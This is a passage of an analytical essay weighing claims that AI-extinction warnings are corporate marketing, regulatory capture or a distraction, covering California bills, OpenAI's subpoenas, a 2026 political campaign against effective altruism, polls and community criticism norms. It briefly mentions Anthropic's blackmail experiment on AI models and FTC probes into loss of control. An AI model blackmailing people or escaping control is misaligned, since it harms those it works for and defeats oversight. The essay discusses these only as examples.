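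California's SB 1047 is a better test because it targeted catastrophic risk. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its opponents said it would crush start-ups and open models and leave the largest companies dominant. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Meta had an obvious reason to object, since it gave its models away, but Google and OpenAI should have welcomed the bill if it protected them from competition.

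Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed another California bill, SB 53, which places its strictest requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That endorsement counts against Sacks's charge, because a company trying to shut out start-ups would not endorse a law that mostly exempts them.

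Anthropic's later proposals go further. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), in November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, government power to block a model's training as well as its release, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Hot Air predicted that the auditors would be his own associates. The American Conservative had raised the same suspicion about METR because of METR's funding. The magazine also reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture is not part of the effective altruism movement, but it has an obvious reason not to upset a client paying it that much.

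Hardly any newcomer could comply with a law that made every developer spend that much on evaluation, but a law that applied only to companies of Anthropic's size would give newcomers an advantage. Suspicions of capture are therefore easier to test by looking at a bill's thresholds, its costs and who licenses the auditors than by trying to establish Amodei's motives.

Anthropic does try to alarm lawmakers. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This motive is useful to know when reading about the experiment, but someone who sincerely feared misaligned AI would want the same thing.

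A subtler accusation is that companies ask for rules they don't expect to get. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* compared Anthropic with the oil companies that announced support for a climate agreement before the 2015 Paris talks. Many of them lobbied against real laws while backing a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to impose. The comparison suits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get approval before a release would be disastrous.

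Amodei says Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If the lead over open models is only about four months, the delay could erase roughly a third of it. But the company may make up some of the time later, and outsiders know the reason for the delay only from the company.

### "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in the rationalist community, responded to these suspicions in his October 2026 post "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot". He wrote that many debates about AI are hard to resolve, but that the stories about marketing, distraction and capture are all "clearly false".

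He first pointed to experts who have no company to promote, citing the level of concern in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This disproves the idea that the companies invented the fear, but it is less evidence of why they repeat it. Doctors with no links to the drug industry agree that high blood pressure is dangerous, but a company that sells blood pressure pills still has its own reasons for paying for posters that warn about it. Alexander also claimed that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but the survey is a poor basis for that comparison because it probably reached too few people at the leading companies.

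Alexander then showed that the companies' leaders were giving these warnings before they had AI companies. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, about eight years before Anthropic existed. He didn't work in technology then, so it is hard to see what commercial interest he could have had. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Alexander says Musk had no AI business at the time, but Musk had already invested in two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious, and said he did so to keep an eye on the technology.

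The argument is weakest for Altman. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But emails later released in a lawsuit show that in May, about three months after the warning, he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk, arguing that somebody other than Google should get there first. A frightening warning was also a good way to recruit people who wanted to build AI safely.

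The journalist Garrison Lovely traced Altman's later statements in his Obsolete Newsletter. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think people would all go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only danger he mentioned was disruption to jobs. A reader suggested that Altman had used the fear of extinction to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once the company could make more money without it. Lovely largely agreed that something like this could have happened, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. Altman's record is consistent with either opportunism or a change of mind as he watched the technology develop.

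Alexander's last argument was that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". If frightening people were good for the AI business, the executives with the most money at stake should be doing it. In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Lovely reviewed public statements by the firms' leaders. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had perhaps gained more than any other from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Among the current heads of these firms, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

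Zuckerberg once tried to have the warnings toned down. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies that do warn of extinction discourage their employees, mainly through cultural pressure, from discussing it in public. He thought a company that wanted to spread the idea would encourage them to.

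This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against opportunism by one company. Microsoft and Amazon were already rich, while a new laboratory had to give investors a reason to choose it. Companies also restrict what staff say about subjects they are happy to advertise, because they want to control the message. And the warnings didn't stop Anthropic from going public at an enormous valuation, though nobody can say what it would have been worth if Amodei had kept quiet.

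### Sincere and profitable

A warning can be both honest and self-interested, though both sides in this argument tend to assume it must be one or the other. The economist Bruce Yandle explained why in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays and didn't want competition. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen cast the people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. But a person who believes in the danger and owns shares in a company that the rules would protect can be both.

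Max von Thun takes roughly this view. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' opinions about safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable, because cheaper models could take their customers. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is much more hostile but also accepts that most people giving the warnings are sincere. It criticises them for considering themselves the only people fit to be in charge.

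Vitalik Buterin, whose cryptocurrency gift made the Future of Life Institute rich, argued against Alexander in November 2026 that a sincere person can do much the same thing as a greedy one. Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) compared this plan with a technology entrepreneur's openly aggressive case for racing ahead. He found the tone very different but the conduct "basically the exact same thing".

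Alexander could fairly reply that it matters what the company does with its lead. But Buterin's comparison shows that even if Amodei means every word, Anthropic may still build the dangerous system, profit from it and end up with fewer competitors. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blamed fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated, which could be true even if nobody planned that outcome.

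### The case that extinction is a distraction

The people best known for this argument study the harms of existing AI. In March 2023 Distributed AI Research Institute founder Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They wrote that the real harms were the exploitation of workers, the mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

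A year later Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that people who promise paradise from superhuman AI and people who warn of doom share a set of beliefs with roots in eugenics. They thought these beliefs had led companies to build systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can test properly, instead of narrow tools for specific jobs. Gebru and Torres agree with MIRI that companies should stop trying to build superhuman AI, but for very different reasons.

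An essay in Prospect in autumn 2026 complained that journalists had assumed Jacob Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger must know best because they worked on the technology. Bender objected that reporters listen in awe to industry insiders, whether optimists or pessimists, and label everyone else "sceptics". She is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse. But giving outsiders more respect wouldn't make the fear of extinction go away, because many outsiders share it.

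AlgorithmWatch's Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp explained why the topic might suit companies. If superintelligence stays under control, they wrote, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore worry about it in public without losing money, while fixing a biased product costs money now. They also argued, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that if calculations count vast numbers of future people, those people will always outweigh present harms, so the two concerns can't be treated as equals. This is a fair objection to some philosophers, but not to people who simply fear that AI will kill them and their children.

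Kayser-Bril wrote that before 2023, American and European officials used "AI risks" to mean documented problems such as discrimination. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril said that a few months later she was pushing to water down the AI Act. The dates don't fit this account very well. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, including duties for systems used in hiring, credit and policing, and the Commission did not propose postponing those duties until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

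### Testing distraction on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction headlines make people care less about other harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across groups.

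The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The rating rose by less in the third experiment, and Hoes and Gilardi could not rule out chance after allowing for the number of tests they had run.

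One result did suggest distraction, as people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

These results count against the claim that a frightening headline makes ordinary readers forget about bias and misinformation, but they don't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate both dangers ten out of ten, whereas an editor with limited front-page space has to choose between them. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

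When the paper was published, Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong to think that extinction warnings distract from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quoted his explanation that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, about campaigning as well as individual opinions. Since 2023, he said, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The concession is significant because Narayanan opposes using extinction probabilities in policy and has no wish to promote the fear of extinction.

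### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

The spring of 2023 is a rougher test, because interest in extinction risk rose suddenly after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the Center for AI Safety's statement. If extinction warnings distract from other concerns, attention to those concerns should have fallen in the following months.

American policy shows little sign that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. At the British government's AI Safety Summit, by contrast, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and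 fairness together. The organisers said that other meetings were already dealing with those subjects.

Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after that spring. In a simple statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, more interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. There was no clear effect for most topics. On Twitter, Bender, Narayanan and other critics of existing AI gained followers at least as quickly as before.

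Foundations also kept funding work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work.

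The environmental movement is also a parallel case. Burning fuel causes both climate change and air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of all deaths. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over the past three decades, while attention to climate change grew.

None of this is conclusive. ChatGPT had increased interest in every AI topic, so present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction, just as pollution might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about climate change. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so a grant in August is weak evidence of a change in mood that spring. The strongest version of the distraction hypothesis, that extinction warnings deprive other causes of attention and money within months, still looks wrong.

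### Lawmakers' time

Neither the experiments nor the 2023 data measured how policymakers spend their time, which is where distraction seems most likely. Legislators have limited time, even if overall attention to AI grows. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them had backed its campaign. In Washington after Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came to a meeting that MIRI's Nate Soares had arranged with one, Mowshowitz reported.

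Those hours would not necessarily have gone to bias or deepfakes otherwise. In a ranking that Mowshowitz cited, American voters put AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime, so a meeting about extinction may well have replaced one about a subject other than AI. The meeting may also have made the legislator more willing to see the next person who wanted to talk about AI.

Time spent on extinction warnings can be wasted even if it takes nothing away from work on other harms. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, thinks that an AI catastrophe is possible but that science-fiction scenarios mostly spread fear. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he complained that these scenarios don't point to realistic policy changes. A lawmaker can do little with a story about a supervirus, but can vote on a bill that requires testing.

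Researchers could measure some of this by counting the hearing hours, parliamentary questions and clauses in bills devoted to extinction and to present harms, before and after the spring of 2023 and again after September 2026. A shift towards extinction would show that the warnings had changed what legislators work on. Whether that shift was a distraction would still depend on the size of the extinction risk, since a large enough risk would justify the attention.

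## What happened when the accusation became a political campaign?

In 2025 OpenAI suspected that rivals were secretly backing its nonprofit critics and used a lawsuit to look for evidence. In September 2026 the US government took up a much broader version of the accusation. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and his officials blamed effective altruism for spreading it.

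### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission in pursuit of profit. In an American civil suit, each side can use subpoenas to demand documents from outsiders, and OpenAI sent subpoenas to groups that had criticised it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reported that the company's leaders seemed to believe in a conspiracy backed by Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. The nonprofits complained that the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

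According to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin in early August, one for him and one for his employer, Encode AI. Encode had worked on SB 53, the California AI bill. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill. He kept quiet until the governor had signed the bill. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that on 19 August a man with legal papers knocked at the home of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee.

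Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that serving papers through a sheriff was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on fitting it to other standards.

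A defendant can fairly ask whether the other side is paying a group that supports it in court, and a subpoena can settle the question, unlike an insinuation in the press. But a dispute about OpenAI's nonprofit mission is a much weaker reason to demand a campaigner's private messages about a state law. Johnston denied ever taking money from Musk, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. The subpoenas did harm whatever the motive. Johnston said in the same article that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage. A federal jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*. The verdict therefore did not settle who was right about the critics.

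### "The whole thing is a hoax"

On Sunday 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, he also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and warned "Traitors" to beware. On Monday he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quoted both of that day's posts. He also phoned a technology conference, through Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, to say that the robots would not take over.

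A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump was accusing people of lying as well as of being wrong. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He seems to have meant this as grounds for suspicion. But if the rules would bankrupt the companies, greed is a poor explanation for why their leaders asked for them.

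Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, offered a milder reading on Tuesday, saying that people had seen this movie before and that Trump only meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That contradicts the most extreme warnings. But someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would also expect humanity to survive, and would still want to reduce that risk.

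Officials then attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described the post as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The department also had a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses of its models.

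David Sacks, who had left his post as the administration's AI czar but still advised Trump, again said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military-industrial complex. The comparison is loose, because arms manufacturers profited from the policies Eisenhower feared they would promote, whereas a nonprofit that wins a moratorium gets no contract from it.

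The longest version of the accusation came that week from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military. Responding in The Free Press to Jacob Coxon's resignation, he argued that effective altruism was behind a baseless panic and that its followers wanted to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. According to a summary in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, he offered Sam Bankman-Fried as a cautionary parallel. Bankman-Fried had promised to spend his cryptocurrency fortune on protecting humanity, then went to prison for stealing billions of dollars from his customers. His case proves that a person can hide self-interest behind talk of protecting humanity, but it is a poor guide to Coxon, who gave up his shares to leave.

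### The memo

On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a memo attacking effective altruism had begun to circulate inside the White House that week. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) later called it "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo had obtained the document and identified its source. It is best described as advice written for Trump by an outside ally, and nothing in their account suggests that the White House adopted it as policy.

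The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "shrimp over families" and foreigners over citizens. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, and described his family's connections to it as "The Anthropic knot". It also mentioned abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without directly connecting Amodei to any of them. The line about shrimp has some basis, since some effective altruists do argue that the suffering of shrimp matters. But none of these points bears on whether AI is dangerous, and someone who is wrong about shrimp could still be right about AI.

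### The arguments about policy

The campaign also made arguments that matter regardless of effective altruism. The main one was that if the United States slowed down alone, China could overtake it, and the world would get the same technology from a less trusted government. This is a serious objection to a long pause by American companies alone, because the best open models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind. It is a much weaker objection to the international effort that the AI companies' employees had asked for in July. The argument also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it, and if that is wrong, winning the race would only mean losing control first.

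Senators disagreed about China at a hearing on rogue AI that autumn. Mowshowitz quoted an observer who said one senator thought China's tightly controlled government would stop as soon as it met the same problems, so there was not really a race, while another thought China had no concern for human life.

A second argument is about growth. Trump predicted that AI and data centres would be a greater engine of economic development than oil or the internet. If AI added one percentage point a year to the growth of the American economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower, or $300 billion a year at today's size. Campaigners for a pause should count that cost, but it is a weak objection to requiring a few weeks of testing before a model is released. The growth argument also fits badly with the word "hoax", since a technology powerful enough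 to outdo oil could presumably also do a lot of damage.

Sankar's complaint about control is partly right. A few hundred unelected people at private companies are making decisions that could affect everyone. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a reprinted leader from *The Economist*, pointed out that effective altruists had helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic in the belief that people who understood the danger should control the technology. They probably sped up its development by adding competitors. But the usual remedy for unaccountable power is a law, and Trump wanted the industry to police itself. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future also distrusted the companies, but concluded that Congress should regulate them strictly.

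Trump also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. It does have some. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents and loss of control, and California's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack on Hugging Face. Such powers mostly work by punishing a company after the event, which deters others. They are well suited to a break-in, where the damage can be repaired, but would be useless after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

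The last argument is that safety rules favour large firms. Whether they do depends on how a particular bill is written. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the rules would bankrupt the industry's leaders, because the same rules are unlikely to both protect big companies and ruin them.

### How the accused replied

Anthropic's leaders had distanced themselves from effective altruism before the memo. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario has said in interviews that he is not a member. These statements deny membership, but not personal and financial ties to the movement. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, was once Dario's roommate, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Standard. The memo, however, overstates the connection, because the movement's founders are usually named as two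 Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, decided to explain itself more openly. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in November that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as an opportunity because people were now curious. He also said it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development had for years received much more of the money. He agreed, though, that AI gets the most emphasis at present. A movement with no leader has trouble answering such a campaign. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income, thought it was good to have no leader but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

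The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. The estimate is a good answer to people who call the movement a cult, but it isn't relevant to AI.

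A more damaging reply is that the campaign picked the wrong target. If most of the public is worried about AI, discrediting one small movement won't remove the worry. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began.

### What the polls asked

Nolan and Forlini cited a Politico poll, and Mowshowitz reprinted results from the Democratic pollster David Shor. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported NBC's midterm exit poll, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported another exit-poll question.

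| Poll, autumn 2026 | Reported question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Does AI pose at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity? | 63% yes |
| Shor | Is it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival? | 64% yes |
| Shor | How likely is AI to put large numbers of people out of work within ten years or so? | 80% "very" or "somewhat" likely |
| NBC exit poll | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | about two-thirds yes |
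| Exit poll | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote? | 56% "crucial" or "a major factor" |

The first two questions are easy to say yes to. "Moderate risk" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and Shor's respondents only had to think it somewhat likely that AI *could* pose a threat. Even so, two pollsters got almost the same answer, and there are far too few effective altruists to explain that result. Shor also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after his questions had mentioned the risk from China.

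None of this shows that the campaign backfired. The reported questions don't mention effective altruism, and Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts all came within a week of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. The polls also differ on how much people care. When Shor asked voters to rank issues, AI came well down the list. The exit-poll question, however, combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose near their homes without having any view on extinction.

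### The midterm elections

The administration's side had also taken large donations from AI executives, so anyone who thinks donations discredit the warnings about AI should be equally suspicious of the reassurances. Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the pro-AI committee, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. In late September he told his colleagues at OpenAI that he had no plans to give more because the committee had become "so much of a distraction". That week Trump met AI executives who, by the advocacy group Public Citizen's count, had together given more than $220 million to his political committee and other projects connected with him.

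On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Public First, the network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its figures. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats and lost most of its riskier bets. The largest of these was on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

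Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited opposition to data centres with helping to decide key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, described national conditions that were strongly unfavourable to Republicans, who might have lost many of these seats anyway. Candidates showed that they could support strict AI laws and win, but given these other influences, the election was not a referendum on extinction.

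The Democrats take control of Congress and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that members say they want. Those announced between 23 November and 1 December concerned companies and the administration, not AI-risk organisations. Several members wanted to question Jensen Huang about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China in breach of export controls, and one wanted to examine the administration's role in approving chip sales there.

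## How do the safety communities respond to their critics?

Rationalists and effective altruists argue mostly on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Anybody can publish criticism there, and the people criticised often reply in the comments. The movement has also paid for criticism, with prizes of up to $50,000. Yet some critics have reported pressure not to publish, and others have hidden their names.

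### Voting

Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the totals affect how prominently each one appears. A long-standing member's vote can count several times as much as a newcomer's. Voting keeps spam and abuse out of sight, but the weighting gives the most influence to people who have spent years writing things that other members like. LessWrong also limits how often people can post once readers have voted down enough of their recent contributions, so an unpopular critic may be unable to answer objections.

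Since 2022, readers have been able to score a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it. This lets them reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject, though they don't have to. Criticism can score well, as Garfinkel's post on Yudkowsky's forecasts did.

The discussion can also improve a criticism. In 2015 the organiser of a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays wrote in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that the site taught people to reason by analogy instead of testing their ideas. One reader found four LessWrong posts about reasoning by analogy, three of which argued against it, and noted that the critic had used an analogy with asteroid research. The critic then made a narrower and more precise objection, that a thought experiment can suggest what to test but should not change anyone's beliefs.

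The replies can be harsh even when they address the argument. One reader commented on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the section on forecasting was among the worst things its author, Ben Landau-Taylor, had written. The reader also claimed to respect him a lot, and expected advanced AI to take longer than many people on the site did. The blogger behind Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a former "doomer", had a better experience. Hundreds of people responded to the blogger's change of heart, mostly with good comments, and persuaded the blogger to drop one part of the argument.

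### Who finishes the reading?

Members of these communities often expect a critic to know the literature, as Kruel found in 2010. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, an admirer of the psychologist Steven Pinker was sad that he had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Another commenter asked what good, widely shared introductions existed, and could name only one person who made them.

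Expecting critics to read the case first is reasonable when they attack a claim that nobody makes, but it also affects who is left to judge the case. The economist Philip Trammell described this problem in 2019. Suppose 1,000 people start a five-part reading list, and after each part a quarter of those remaining find it unconvincing and stop. About 237 people finish, and nearly all of them agree with it. Someone could then truthfully say that almost everyone who has read the whole case accepts it, even though about three-quarters of the people who started found it unconvincing and stopped.

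Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has worked within effective altruism, cited selection effects as one of his main reasons for doubt in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no comparable community had spent as long looking for counterarguments. People who found the case weak mostly left, so the remaining experts are disproportionately believers, and a newcomer who asks them whether the arguments are sound will hear that they are. Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning about machines unlike any that existed.

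The safety communities usually reply that selection also affects who doubts the risk. People who fear AI may refuse to work for the companies building it, which leaves those companies with staff who worry less. Somebody who stops reading early may also miss the answer to the objection that made them stop. Both points are fair, but agreement among people who chose the field because they agreed is still weak evidence. A reader still has to examine the arguments, or ask people who had no prior reason to accept or reject them.

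### Drafts, pseudonyms and grants

Karnofsky showed the Singularity Institute a draft of his 2012 review, and many people on the EA Forum now consider this good manners. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing contributor, argued for it in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023). A small organisation that first sees a criticism when it is published must drop its work to answer, and many readers will see the criticism but never the reply. Seeing a draft also lets the organisation correct mistakes before they spread.

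However, the custom takes up critics' time and identifies them to the powerful organisation they are criticising. A junior researcher may reasonably prefer to publish without warning, or not at all. Pseudonyms protect people who might lose a job or a grant, but readers can't tell whether an anonymous writer has a grudge or works for a rival.

Critics who use pseudonyms are afraid largely because the field has so few funders. For years, an AI safety researcher who annoyed Open Philanthropy had few other places to apply, whereas a biologist who annoys one foundation can apply to others. This can discourage criticism even if no funder punishes anyone, because applicants rarely learn exactly why they were turned down, and a critic who is turned down can always suspect that the criticism was the reason.

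### Paying for criticism

In 2022 the EA Forum's organisers ran a contest for criticism and "red teaming", which means attacking one's own side's plans to find their weaknesses. They received more than 300 entries and awarded about $120,000. The top prize went to Alex Bates, who showed how the spreadsheet GiveWell uses to compare charities could deal better with uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won a large prize for her review of Open Philanthropy's well-known forecast of when AI would arrive, which was based on comparisons between computers and brains. A smaller prize went to an essay arguing that the effective altruism movement was susceptible to conflicts of interest.

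Scott Alexander had warned that summer, in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, that such contests might attract the wrong kind of criticism. He observed that psychiatrists will applaud a sweeping attack on psychiatry, because it doesn't oblige any of them to do anything, but get much angrier at a complaint about a particular treatment. The results were better than he feared, since Bates and Lin had both written about particular calculations. But Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the contest's rules took most of the movement's assumptions for granted, which made it hard to submit an entry that challenged them.

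Open Philanthropy addressed Sempere's complaint more directly with its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which paid people to look for arguments that might change the funder's mind. It asked entrants how likely advanced AI was by 2043, and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Six entries shared $225,000, and all six gave reasons to think that advanced AI was further off or less dangerous than many effective altruists believed.

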